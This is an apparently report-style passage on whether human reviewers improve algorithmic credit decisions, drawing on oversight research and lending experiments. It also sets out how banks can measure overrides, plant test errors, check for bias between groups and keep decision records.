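Green (2021) makes the central objection to relying on human reviewers in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, which examines 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies on public-sector algorithms. Some of these policies restrict decisions made solely by machine, some stress that staff must be free to depart from the algorithm, and some call for "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that all three approaches assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, when they mostly cannot.

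Rules that restrict solely automated decisions don't cover most of the contested uses, because a person already signs off on those decisions. The rules also encourage sign-offs in name only. Letting people overrule an algorithm helps only if they do it when the algorithm is wrong. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they really were. American judges had the opposite problem. They often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which inflated detention rates. Telling staff to be more sceptical of the algorithm might have helped the police, but it would have made the judges' decisions worse.

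Policies on meaningful oversight generally call for reviewers to have authority, understand the system and weigh other information. The judges already had authority. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. Automation bias also persisted in studies where people had been trained and explicitly told to verify the machine's output.

An organisation usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, but then asks the same staff to judge when its predictions are wrong, which is harder than their previous job of making the predictions.

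Green's second complaint is that oversight policies make weak algorithms look safe and shift the blame for their mistakes to the people who use them. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man based on a facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief all blamed the investigators, even though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. An underwriter with six minutes per case could likewise be blamed for the mistakes of a model that someone else bought.

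Green would require an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and would not leave the algorithm to decide alone. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. A bank has no equivalent of that public vote, but its board could demand the same evidence before it approves a model.

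The critique is strong against reviewers who see only what the algorithm saw, but weaker against those who have more information. For example, an underwriter who finds two salary payments filed as gifts can correct the error by reading a payslip, even if she can't predict defaults better than the model. Green acknowledges one partial exception of this general kind, an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of a screening tool's errors.

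Green also doubts the value of review on request, because it puts the burden on people who have already been harmed and because the reviewer is unlikely to decide better than the machine. The first point is right, and low request rates support it. The second is doubtful for someone like the electrician, who sent a letter proving that the phone company had made a mistake.

### When review lowers the number of errors

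A simple calculation shows how good reviewers have to be. Let *e* be the share of the model's outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that reviewers catch and correct, and *f* the share of correct outputs that they wrongly reverse. After review, the error rate is:

*e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *f*

The first term is the errors reviewers miss, and the second is the errors they add. Review therefore lowers the total only if *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*.

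A difference of one percentage point in how often reviewers reverse correct decisions can determine whether human review reduces errors or adds to them. Suppose a model makes 10,000 decisions and gets 5% of them wrong, or 500. Reviewers catch 40% of these errors, or 200. If they also reverse 2% of the 9,500 correct decisions, they add 190 errors, and the error rate falls slightly, from 5% to 4.9%. If they reverse 3%, they add 285 errors, and the rate rises to 5.85%.

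When every decision is either right or wrong, the condition is that more than half of all overrides must be correct. In the first case, 200 of 390 are correct (51%), and in the second, 200 of 485 are (41%).

The better the model, the harder this becomes. The table keeps the catch rate at 40%.

| Model's error rate | Highest share of correct outputs that reviewers can reverse before review does harm |
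|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 2.1% |
| 10% | 4.4% |
| 20% | 10% |

A reviewer who improves a poor model's decisions can make a good model's decisions worse while working the same way. A bank that replaces its model should therefore not assume that its old review process still helps.

### Bankers who did worse than their AI

The largest experiment close to banking comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) tested 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, about half from banking and half from human resources.

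The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. In the lending task, each applicant received 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300 through an investment, and then chose how much to repay. The researchers used the results to train two AI models to predict who would repay well. The "generic" model took account of gender and nationality, and the "fair" one did not.

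Each professional then saw twelve pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair, with help from the generic AI, the fair AI or neither. Those with AI saw a grade for each applicant and a mark for each characteristic that the AI counted. They also knew whether their AI took account of gender and nationality. Bankers earned more if the applicants they chose repaid more.

| Average repayment on 100 units lent | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
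|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants whom the bankers chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Applicants whom the AI recommended | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |

Bankers without AI did no better than chance, and AI did not improve their results. They would have earned more by always following its recommendations. Across both professions, people followed even the strongest recommendations only about 55% of the time. A conference paper on the same experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues), calls this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good, and reports observing no automation bias.

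The advice still had some influence. The generic AI favoured men and Germans, and it moved the professionals' choices in that direction. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, and their own preferences about applicants influenced them as much with AI as without it. They also rejected enough good advice to lose its benefit.

These results may not apply directly to a loan department. The applicants were playing a game for a few euros, not repaying a mortgage. The researchers did not test their models on a new group of people, so the AI's advantage may be overstated. Most importantly, they deliberately gave the professionals only the facts the AI had, so nobody could ask for a payslip or telephone an applicant. The experiment is good evidence about underwriters who see a score and a short summary, but much weaker evidence about those who have the whole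 file.

### Lenders with information of their own

People did better in a field experiment with real credit. For *Machine plus man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) worked with an American service that uses AI to score companies for suppliers, which act as lenders by letting customers pay after delivery. The design and figures here come from the 2019 working paper, *Machine + Man*.

The researchers randomly gave about half of 428 lenders an on-screen slider that let them raise or lower the credit line the model recommended for a customer. The instructions told them to move it if they had private information about that customer. The other lenders saw no change. None of them knew they were in an experiment.

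Lenders with the slider departed further from the model's recommendations. They moved credit from some customers to others without lending more in total. Over the next two months, payment defaults fell by 13% more in their portfolios than in the control group's.

The improvement came mainly from private companies with no social media accounts. For public companies, and for private ones that were active online, the lenders with more discretion did no better than the control group. This fits the idea that people help most when the model has little information. Discretion led to worse payment records among customers that many suppliers competed for, though lenders with the slider gained more orders overall. They may have accepted more risk on purpose to win sales.

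The experiment compares more discretion with less, because lenders in the control group could already depart from the model to some extent. Two months is also a short time to judge credit, and the debts were interest-free trade debts, not personal loans. Costello sat on the service's advisory board, which the paper discloses.

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a later experiment in which people and algorithms evaluated loan applications together. The experiment varied how much information the human evaluators had and whether they could see the algorithm's rationale. Joint decisions were better than those made by people or the algorithm alone. Lu said in an interview (Arizona State University, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026) that the algorithm was already very accurate and that the gain came from a fairly small number of corrections. Evaluators who disagreed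 with the algorithm too often made the results worse, as the error condition would predict.

The best overrides came when the factors the algorithm highlighted seemed to contradict each other. Joint decisions by people and the algorithm also rejected fewer qualified borrowers without significantly increasing risky approvals.

### Loan officers with time, authority and other motives

Even a well-equipped reviewer can add little. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. An AI model recommends whether to approve each loan and on what terms. A loan officer then talks to the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision. This process is close to what regulators mean by meaningful involvement.

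The researchers compared the profit on about 18,500 approved loans with an estimate of what the AI's terms would have earned. In the detailed results, the officers' terms earned an average of 13,153 yuan per loan, less than the estimated 13,377 on the AI's terms, although the researchers write in the introduction that officers added profit on average. Officers did better on 52% of the loans, but a small number of very bad results lowered their average.

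This comparison does not show what would have happened without the officers. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of these loans, but the calculation counts them as though the company had made them on the AI's terms. It also leaves out every application the officers refused. The paper is more useful for showing when officers do better or worse.

Loan officers did better when their notes contained facts that were hard to put into a model, such as a client's explanation of a lawsuit or a relative's willingness to help with repayments. When an officer recorded family support, profit relative to the AI's estimate was higher by about 0.9% of the amount lent. Officers did worse with borrowers from their own home town, and when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues. These are correlations, but they suggest that officers use their discretion to act on useful information and also to do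 favours and meet sales targets.

In a randomised experiment in car lending, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025, *Rise of the Machines*) found that algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans, but much worse on risky and complex ones. The experiment did not test how well people review an algorithm's decisions, but it does cast doubt on the common assumption that difficult cases should go to a person.

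### What the error count leaves out

The calculation with *e*, *c* and *f* treats all errors as equally bad. In the nurse's bank, a repaid loan earns £300 and a default loses £6,000, so the review that cut errors from 500 to 490 could still lose the bank money. In an extreme case, all 200 corrections would approve good applicants who had been refused, and all 190 new mistakes would approve applicants who then default. The bank would gain £60,000 and lose £1.14 million. A review can also add errors but save money, if reviewers stop a few very costly approvals and wrongly refuse many small loans. A bank should therefore weight each kind of error by the harm it causes, including harm to the customer, which a profit figure omits.

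It also isn't always clear what counts as an error. About fourteen in fifteen applicants with a score of 590 would repay, so if an error means refusing someone who would have repaid, nearly all the bank's refusals at that score are errors, even though they follow from its prices. It is better to judge reviewers on whether they catch decisions that rely on a false income or misapply the bank's own rule. These errors are much rarer, but a reviewer can check for them, whereas nobody can tell from a file whether a particular borrower will repay.

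The calculation also counts each correction as one error fixed, although it may prevent hundreds more. If an underwriter notices that the model has put a customer's income at zero because a payroll company changed its payment references, the bank can fix the model for everyone that company pays, provided someone reports the problem.

Finally, some of the value of involving a person is unrelated to accuracy. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) tested this with customers of a large German savings bank who had money to invest in personal loans. An AI model produced advice, which bankers could then change. Their changes did not lower its average quality. The researchers randomly gave customers either the AI's advice or the bankers' version.

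Customers followed the advice more closely when a banker had taken part, especially for riskier investments, and ended up better off. Knowing that the banker had used AI made no significant difference. A further online experiment suggested that people followed the advice more closely because they felt emotional trust in a person, and found no evidence that they expected better advice.

This supports the argument that people value human involvement for its own sake. But it also gives some support to Green's worry about false security. If a person's presence reassures customers regardless of how well that person does the work, a customer may accept a refusal because an underwriter signed it, even if the underwriter never opened the file. A nominal sign-off also provides none of the dignity that would justify a review with no effect on errors, because nobody has listened to the customer.

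### Checking generated text and AI agents

The lending studies above concern scores, recommendations and loan terms, whereas a reviewer of generated text may have to check dozens of statements in one document. Suppose a credit memo contains 40 factual claims, and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. About a third of such memos will contain at least one mistake. If a reviewer catches 40% of the mistakes and adds none, about 21% of all memos will still contain at least one. If the reviewer catches 80%, about 8% will.

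The trivia experiment on source links in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* gives a rough idea of how well people catch an AI's mistakes. When answers came without sources or explanations, participants accepted right and wrong ones at rates that imply their judgement would beat copying the AI only if it was wrong more than 60% of the time. With links to sources, the threshold falls to about 46%. Both figures are far above the error rate any bank would accept in a tool. An analyst with the bank statements open should do much better, but the figures are a reason not to ask staff to check text using general knowledge alone.

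With AI agents, the timing and cost of errors matter more than their number. Suppose staff receive 500 proposed actions a day and 2% of them are wrong. If approvers catch 40% of the wrong ones and block 3% of the correct ones, they stop about 4 bad actions and 15 good ones. The review therefore creates more errors than it prevents. But it could still be worthwhile, because a blocked payment usually means a delay, while a payment to a thief may be impossible to recover. Review is probably not worthwhile for a small refund that the bank can easily reverse.

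Approvers also need to see the customer's original message. If an agent misreads it and then carries out the wrong request perfectly, every later step will look correct.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Showing reviewers the model's reasons has the most direct support from lending research, but only when they also have other information. Lu reports that in an experiment by Wang and colleagues, seeing the algorithm's reasons hardly changed how often evaluators disagreed with it, but made their overrides more selective and more effective. In Lu and Zhang's field experiment at a large Asian microloan company, reported in *1 + 1 > 2?*, evaluators improved significantly when they had both a large amount of information and the machine's explanations. The combination also reduced gender bias.

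Explanations alone have helped reviewers less. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study saw how the AI marked each characteristic, but this didn't help them. Explanations probably help only when reviewers have something to check them against. An underwriter can check "income too low" against the salary records, but if those records aren't available, the explanation only makes the recommendation more persuasive.

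Asking reviewers to record their own view first also has experimental support, though less of it comes from lending. Green cites two studies in which prompts of this kind improved decisions made with algorithms, and considers the method promising. It makes sense as a defence against deferring to the machine, but may do less for people who already trust themselves too much, as the Joint Research Centre's bankers seem to have done. Committing to a view may make them slower to give it up. A bank that adopts the method should check that it raises *c* without raising *f*.

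Training has weaker support. According to Green, it can reduce some aspects of automation bias but does not eliminate it. Experience is no guarantee either, since 44% of the Joint Research Centre's participants had worked in their field for more than five years and 55% often used decision support systems. In interviews afterwards, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the centre's summary, recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases. Such feedback seems more promising than more training on automation bias, but the experiment did not test it.

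The case for limiting workloads is plausible but indirect. Chen and colleagues found that loan officers contributed less at the busiest hours and on working days around national holidays, when they were probably tired or distracted. The study did not assign workloads at random, so it does not show how many cases a day are too many. It does show that a well-intended policy can add to the pressure on officers. In July 2024 the company began judging its officers explicitly on the quality of their loans as well as the number. Officers then made better use of what they learned from borrowers, and personal ties and targets did less damage, but fatigue and distrust of the AI did more damage.

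The error condition supports sending people only the cases in which the model is uncertain, because review helps most where *e* is high. Suppose the 1,000 least certain of the 10,000 decisions contain 250 of the 500 errors. Reviewers who catch 40% of those errors and wrongly reverse 3% of the correct decisions would fix 100 decisions and spoil about 23, lowering the overall error rate from 5% to about 4.2%. Reviewing all 10,000 decisions at the same rates would take ten times the work and raise the error rate to 5.85%.

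That result assumes that people judge uncertain cases as well as easy ones, which the car-lending experiment gives reason to doubt. If reviewers caught only 20% of the errors in the uncertain group and wrongly reversed 10% of its correct decisions, they would fix 50 decisions and make 75 others wrong, so the bank would make fewer mistakes by keeping the model's decisions.

It therefore matters why the model is uncertain. A person is likely to weigh many conflicting facts worse than the model does, but can find a missing fact or correct a wrong one. In Costello and colleagues' study, lenders improved on the model mainly for companies with little public information. This favours referring applicants whose stated and estimated incomes differ widely, or whose credit files are thin, rather than everyone within 15 points of the cut-off.

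## Measuring overrides and keeping the evidence

A bank has to measure whether its own reviewers help, because it cannot infer this from research on other lenders' reviewers. It has to count its reviewers' decisions, compare them with later outcomes, and keep enough evidence for someone else to check the result.

### The measures

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), an American bank supervisor, gives the basic formulas for measuring overrides in its manual for credit card examiners, but they work for any scored loan. They are in the chapter *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2024), whose text dates from 2007.

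Suppose a lender has a cut-off of 600 and the same profits and losses per loan as the nurse's bank. It receives 10,000 applications, of which 7,000 pass the cut-off and 3,000 fail. Staff decline 350 of those who pass and approve 240 of those who fail. (These figures, and the others in this lender's example, are invented.)

| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High-side override rate | Declines among applicants who passed ÷ applicants who passed | 350 ÷ 7,000 = 5% |
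| Low-side override rate | Approvals among applicants who failed ÷ applicants who failed | 240 ÷ 3,000 = 8% |
| Overall override rate | All overrides ÷ all applications | 590 ÷ 10,000 = 5.9% |
| One reviewer's rate | The reviewer's overrides ÷ cases the reviewer decided | 18 ÷ 300 = 6% |
| Share for one reason | Overrides with that reason ÷ all overrides in the same direction | 120 ÷ 240 = 50% |
| Review time | Median minutes from opening a case to deciding it | 5 minutes |
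| Later default rate | Overridden approvals that default within two years ÷ all overridden approvals | 22 ÷ 240 = 9% |
| One customer group's low-side rate | Approvals among the group's applicants who failed ÷ the group's applicants who failed | 50 ÷ 1,000 = 5% |

A reviewer's override rate should be calculated from only the applicants the reviewer saw, because software approves most high scorers without review. If staff saw only 1,000 of the 7,000 applicants who passed and declined 350, they overrode the model in 35% of the cases they reviewed, although the high-side rate is still 5%. A bank that reports only the 5% would miss how often its reviewers override the model.

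An override count misses some decisions. Correcting an input is not an override, so the bank should also count corrections that change the outcome. Dan Immergluck, an academic, warned in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Perspectives on Credit Scoring and Fair Mortgage Lending* that a lender could leave overrides to its mortgage brokers and then report few or none of its own.

Review time is the weakest of these measures because a quick decision may be a good one, and a case can stay open on the screen while the underwriter does something else. The share of cases that a reviewer decides without opening any documents is stronger evidence of inadequate review.

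### What the 240 approvals suggest

Of the 240 applicants whom staff approved below the cut-off, 22 default, or about 9%, compared with 4% of those approved just above it. The 95% interval for the override default rate, roughly the range of true rates consistent with 22 defaults in 240 loans, is 6% to 13%, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If the lender earns £300 on each repaid loan and loses £6,000 on each default, its net loss on these overrides is about £67,000.

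People below the cut-off ought to default more often than people above it, so it is fairer to the underwriters to compare the default rate of these 240 people with the rate the model predicted for them. On this lender's scale, a score of 580 means a 9% chance of default. If the 240 scored around 580, the underwriters did no better than picking applicants at random at that score. If they scored around 570, where the model predicts 12%, the underwriters chose well, but not well enough for the loans to make money. If they scored around 595, where it predicts 6%, the underwriters chose applicants who were riskier than average for their score.

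Suppose the average prediction was 9%, for the group as a whole and for each reason that staff gave.

| Reason for approval | Loans | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented income or contract that the model did not see | 120 | 5 | 4% |
| Long-standing customer | 80 | 9 | 11% |
| Other | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| Total | 240 | 22 | 9% |

The documented approvals did about as well as ordinary approvals above the cut-off, and the "other" category did badly. The sample is small, so the true rate behind the 20% could be anywhere from about 10% to 35%. Still, the lender knows which 40 files to read first, and a ban on all overrides would have blocked the useful half too.

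This evidence takes a long time to gather. The OCC noted in 1997 that it can take a lender 18 to 24 months to tell how good its accepted applicants were. A bank that changes its override rules therefore also needs measures that give results sooner.

### What nobody can know about the 350 refusals

The 350 applicants whom staff declined despite scores above the cut-off got no loans, so they have no default rate. If 3% of them would have defaulted, as the model predicted, about 340 would have repaid and the lender gave up some £39,000 of profit. But the underwriters disputed that prediction, so it can't be used to judge whether they were right.

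A partial remedy is reject inference, in which lenders assume how refused applicants would have behaved. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* describes it as a way to reduce the bias from building a model only on accepted applicants. It helps little here because the assumptions normally come from application data, and the underwriter declined for a reason outside that data.

The most direct way to find out how declined applicants would have repaid is to lend to some of them. In an example from the OCC's 1996 handbook *Credit Card Lending*, a bank makes 1,000 card offers, including 50 to people whose late payments would normally exclude them, and compares the two groups for perhaps as long as 18 months. The FDIC considers it too costly, and possibly harmful, to lend to people the bank would otherwise reject just to improve a model. That objection is strong for applicants who failed the cut-off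 but weaker for those who passed it and whom an underwriter rejected for a doubtful reason, provided the bank leaves out anyone who may be committing fraud or cannot afford the loan. Even then, a test of 50 loans would reveal only a large difference between the groups.

### Where the 10% limit came from

Bankers have long repeated that examiners object when a lender overrides more than 10% of its scores. In December 1999 a reader asked the newsletter Compliance Action (1999) whether this was true and where it was written. The newsletter replied that the "word on the street" was that examiners were using the figure, at least at the OCC. It added that the figure was not in the examination procedures and was not a safe rule to follow, but did not explain where the number came from.

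Two OCC documents and the FDIC's two chapters from the time also set no override percentage for all banks, so the 10% limit was at most a habit among some examiners. In 1996 the OCC told examiners to compare a bank's override rates with those described as reasonable in the scorecard's own manual. Under its 1997 bulletin, since withdrawn, each bank set its own maximum.

A 10% limit would be a poor rule, because the invented lender meets it on all three portfolio rates yet loses money on its low-side overrides. The limit also ignores volume. A small lender with 250 failing applicants a month and a steady low-side rate of 8% would exceed 10% by chance in about one month in ten. A large lender with 3,000 could go from 8% to 9.9%, which is almost certainly a real change, without exceeding the limit.

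Compliance Action suggested starting an internal audit at an override rate of 5% or less, and looking for patterns by branch and by loan officer. That is a sensible prompt for asking questions. A bank with a few years of data can do better by working out its normal range for each product and investigating when the rate rises above or falls below it.

### Planted errors

A very low override rate is harder to interpret, because it may mean that the model is good or that nobody is reading the files. The FDIC lists extremely low volumes of policy exceptions among its warning signs, because the policy may be too vague for anything to count as an exception.

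Suppose two underwriters each review 1,000 recommendations and override 10, all correctly. The model made 12 mistakes in the first underwriter's cases and 50 in the second's. Their override rates are identical, but the first caught 83% of the mistakes and the second caught 20%. In live work, nobody knows how many mistakes the model made, so the bank can't calculate these percentages.

The bank can test whether reviewers catch errors by planting some. It takes old cases, replaces the identities, and introduces an error that a careful reader could find, such as a salary payment filed as a gift or a default that belongs to someone else. It then mixes these cases into the ordinary queue. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

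A few precautions make the results worth having:

- Staff should know that the bank runs such tests, but not which cases are tests.
- The software must remove each test case before it triggers a letter, a credit search or a payment.
- Planted errors should be rare, since a reviewer who meets one every hour will be more alert than usual.
- The bank should add altered cases that are still correct, so that it also learns how often reviewers reverse good decisions. Otherwise someone who rejects everything gets a perfect score.

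At one test case in every hundred, an underwriter who handles 80 referrals a day would see 40 planted errors in 50 working days. Suppose she catches 10 of them. Her catch rate is 25%, but 40 cases is a small sample. A standard formula for the 95% interval, the Wilson interval, is:

[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] ÷ [1 + *z*²/*n*]

Here *p* is the catch rate of 0.25, *n* is the 40 cases, and *z* is 1.96, the value for a 95% interval. The interval is about 14% to 40%, so the bank can be fairly confident that she misses more than half of such errors. But it can't confidently rank her below a colleague who caught 16 of 40, because his interval, 26% to 55%, overlaps hers. Results for a whole team are much more precise. If ten underwriters together catch 100 of 400, the interval narrows to about 21% to 29%, assuming the cases are independent.

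The catch rate can also be used to make a rough estimate of how many real errors a reviewer missed. Dividing the number she found by her catch rate gives the probable total. The second underwriter above found 10 real errors and had a catch rate of 20%, so the total was probably about 50 (10 ÷ 0.20), and she missed about 40. If the 20% came from catching 8 of 40 planted errors, the total could be anywhere from about 30 to 95. The estimate also assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, and bank staff may well plant the kinds they already know about.

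### Whether overrides favour one group

The best-documented American case on overrides concerns Deposit Guaranty National Bank, which lent in Mississippi, Louisiana and Arkansas. According to the Department of Justice's *Complaint*, its loan officers had broad discretion to override the scores on home improvement loans. From 1995 to 1997 the bank refused 8.9% of white applicants and 32.0% of African-American applicants.

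Those raw rates don't prove discrimination, because the groups may have differed in income or credit history, and about a third of the applications had no score. The OCC therefore analysed the scored loans and controlled for the other factors the bank used. It concluded that African-American applicants were at least three times as likely to be refused as similar white applicants. The government alleged that the bank overrode passing scores more often, and failing scores less often, when the applicant was African-American.

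The bank denied this and settled without a trial. It paid $3 million into a compensation fund under the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*. The bank that had acquired it agreed to keep branch loan officers out of underwriting, limit the percentage of overrides, review every refusal a second time, and analyse its lending by race each month.

A bank can run a simpler version of the OCC's test on its own figures. Suppose the invented lender's 3,000 failing applicants belong to two groups, A and B.

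| Score | Group A approved | Group B approved |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 points below the cut-off | 168 of 1,200 (14%) | 36 of 300 (12%) |
| Further below | 22 of 800 (2.8%) | 14 of 700 (2%) |
| All | 190 of 2,000 (9.5%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |

Overall, group A gets overrides at nearly twice group B's rate. Most of the gap is because more of group B scored far below the cut-off, where staff approve hardly anyone. Within each score band the gap is small. If staff treated the groups alike, a difference this large would still turn up about one time in five.

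Comparing people with equal scores misses any unfairness in the scores themselves and any earlier help, such as asking only some applicants for payslips. The lender should therefore also run the same comparison on document requests, corrections and high-side refusals. Later defaults can also point to unequal treatment. If 20 of group A's 190 loans default (11%) but only 2 of group B's 50 (4%), staff may have demanded stronger evidence from group B. Two defaults are far too few to settle this, but the difference would be a good reason to read matched files from both groups side by side.

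In the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis series, Chris Aldridge of Fifth Third Bank described another method, a weekly second review of every refused mortgage application from a minority applicant. This can help applicants whom the bank wrongly refused, but testing for discrimination also requires checking whether the bank approved white applicants with the same weaknesses.

Many lenders don't hold the data for these tests. American lenders must record race for most home loans but generally may not ask about it for other consumer credit, and European law restricts the use of data on ethnic origin. Some American lenders estimate ethnicity from surnames and addresses. These estimates are accurate enough to look for patterns across thousands of applicants, but not to identify any one applicant's ethnicity. Most lenders do know applicants' ages.

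### The decision record

The OCC also found that Deposit Guaranty had documented its criteria poorly. A bank that believes it had legitimate reasons for a pattern of overrides needs to have written them down when it made the decisions, in the decision record (the stored account of one decision).

Suppose Reed, the underwriter from the translator's case, approves a school cook who scored 592. The record might contain:

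| Field | Entry | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Application 48213, £6,000 over three years | Finding the file without searching by name |
| Inputs | Income £2,050, card use 61%, each with its source and date | Checking facts, and running the model again |
| Model and rule | Personal loan score, version 7.2; cut-off 600 | Finding every case that a faulty version touched |
| Output | 592, decline; main factor "short time in current job" | Showing what the machine recommended |
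| First view | "Affordable, stable work, likely approve", locked at 10:06 | Showing that Reed thought about it before seeing the score |
| Evidence opened | Employment contract, two payslips | Showing what Reed looked at |
| Action | Approve: low-side override | Counting overrides |
| Reason | "Contract not in model"; permanent since September | Comparing reasons with later defaults |
| Authority | Reed, underwriter, up to 15 points below the cut-off and £10,000; no second approval needed | Checking that Reed was allowed to do it |
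| Times | Opened 10:02, decided 10:09 | Measuring review time |
| Message | Offer letter, version 3, sent 10:15 | Showing what the customer learned |
| Later events | Corrections, review requests, missed payments | Measuring results |

Software should fill in everything except the first view and the reason, since a busy person is likely to make mistakes in the rest. The entry has to store copies of the input values, because a link to the credit bureau's file will show different figures next month. Nobody should be able to edit an entry afterwards, though staff can add a dated correction.

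A bank needs to keep the override code on a loan for as long as the loan exists. The FDIC tells examiners to check whether a bank drops or changes its exception codes in ways that distort the tracking. If the bank removes the code from the cook's loan after a year of good payments, overrides will look worse than they are because the tracking no longer counts that loan.

### Retention, access and privacy

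Legal minimum periods for keeping records range from months to years, and the shortest are too short for checking overrides against loan outcomes. A bank that deletes a record after six months cannot compare the override with a default in month twenty. For approved loans, it makes sense to keep the record until the loan ends and the time for complaints has passed.

European data protection law doesn't let a bank keep personal data longer than it needs them, and the bank has no loan to manage for a refused applicant. It can delete the data in stages, starting with payslip images once nobody can still contest the decision. It can keep the score, reason and outcome longer for the fairness tests, with a code number in place of the name and address.

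Staff should have access only to the data their job requires. Underwriters need to see their own cases, and the team that maintains the model needs inputs and outcomes but no names. Data on ethnicity, whether real or estimated, should be kept in a separate store that underwriters cannot open. The system should log who looks at each record, because staff may be tempted to read a neighbour's loan application.

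Customers can often obtain what staff write about them, which is another reason to ask underwriters to record facts rather than impressions such as "seems unreliable". Notes about suspected money laundering need to be stored separately with restricted access, because the bank is not allowed to reveal them.

Review times and catch rates are also personal data about staff. The bank should tell staff in advance what it measures and why. It should use individual results carefully, because an underwriter who can lose a bonus over 40 test cases will start trying to spot the tests instead of reading the files.

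### What an examiner looks at

The FDIC has its examiners review the number and types of a bank's overrides and determine whether they have affected the quality of the bank's lending. Examiners also verify that managers read the override reports and that the bank tracks how overridden loans perform, but the FDIC sets no threshold for passing this review.

The FDIC's *Credit Card Pre-Examination Request List* (2007) sets out the records a bank may have to produce before an examination. For each scorecard, these include the override reports and the odds tables, which give the expected defaults at each score. They also include the scorecards' validations, a list of all models with the dates of their latest tests, recent changes to underwriting policy, and the exception reports and committee minutes that senior managers use. The FDIC encourages banks to submit reports they already use, partly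 so that examiners can judge their quality.

The override report can be short. The OCC suggested including monthly and year-to-date override volumes in each direction, a comparison with earlier periods and with the bank's own benchmark, and the reasons for the overrides. It also recommended a chronology log, a dated list of events such as a new marketing campaign or a change in override policy. A manager can then use the log, rather than rely on someone's memory, to explain why low-side overrides doubled in March, for example.

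Examiners may also pick individual decisions to review. A bank can prepare by choosing 25 overrides at random each quarter and asking someone outside the lending team to reconstruct them, including by running the old model version on the stored inputs. The record of the cook's case passes this test if the model produces 592 again.

### When a measure passes its limit

A limit is useful only if the bank has decided beforehand who investigates and how soon. The responses below are suggestions.

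| What happened | Check first | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| The low-side rate leaves its normal range | Which reasons and products grew | Build a recurring, documented reason into the model or a policy rule; otherwise narrow who may approve |
| Overridden approvals default more often than the model predicted | Results by reason, then by reviewer | Stop accepting the reason that performs worst |
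| Reviewers catch fewer than half of planted errors | Caseload, and whether the screen shows source figures | Fewer cases per person, a better screen, then training |
| Scores and documents do not explain a gap between groups | Matched files, with legal advice | Suspend discretion in that area, reopen the refusals and compensate people where necessary |
| Nobody can reproduce a sampled decision | Which system failed to store what | Repair it, and search for other cases with the same gap |

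Frequent overrides may be a sign of a flaw in the model. SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, lists adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding a model as possible responses when its results persistently miss the bank's own thresholds. If underwriters keep overriding the model to approve applicants with new permanent job contracts, and those applicants keep repaying, the bank should add the contract to the model's inputs.

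Missing many errors doesn't prove that reviewers left a decision solely to the automated system, because a person can consider a case properly and still miss an error. But if the reviewers also open no documents and decide in seconds, a British or EU bank should reclassify those refusals as solely automated.

Changing the policy can lower the number of overrides without improving anything. The FDIC expects some banks to respond to a high volume of exceptions by revising the policy, and has examiners assess how the revision affects the bank's risk. A lender that lowers its cut-off score from 600 to 580 will eliminate most of its low-side overrides while still making the same loans to the same people.

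The limit should also never work as a quota. If managers allow 240 low-side approvals a month and staff have used them all by the 25th, an applicant with a permanent contract and a score of 592 who would have got a loan on the 3rd will be refused on the 28th.
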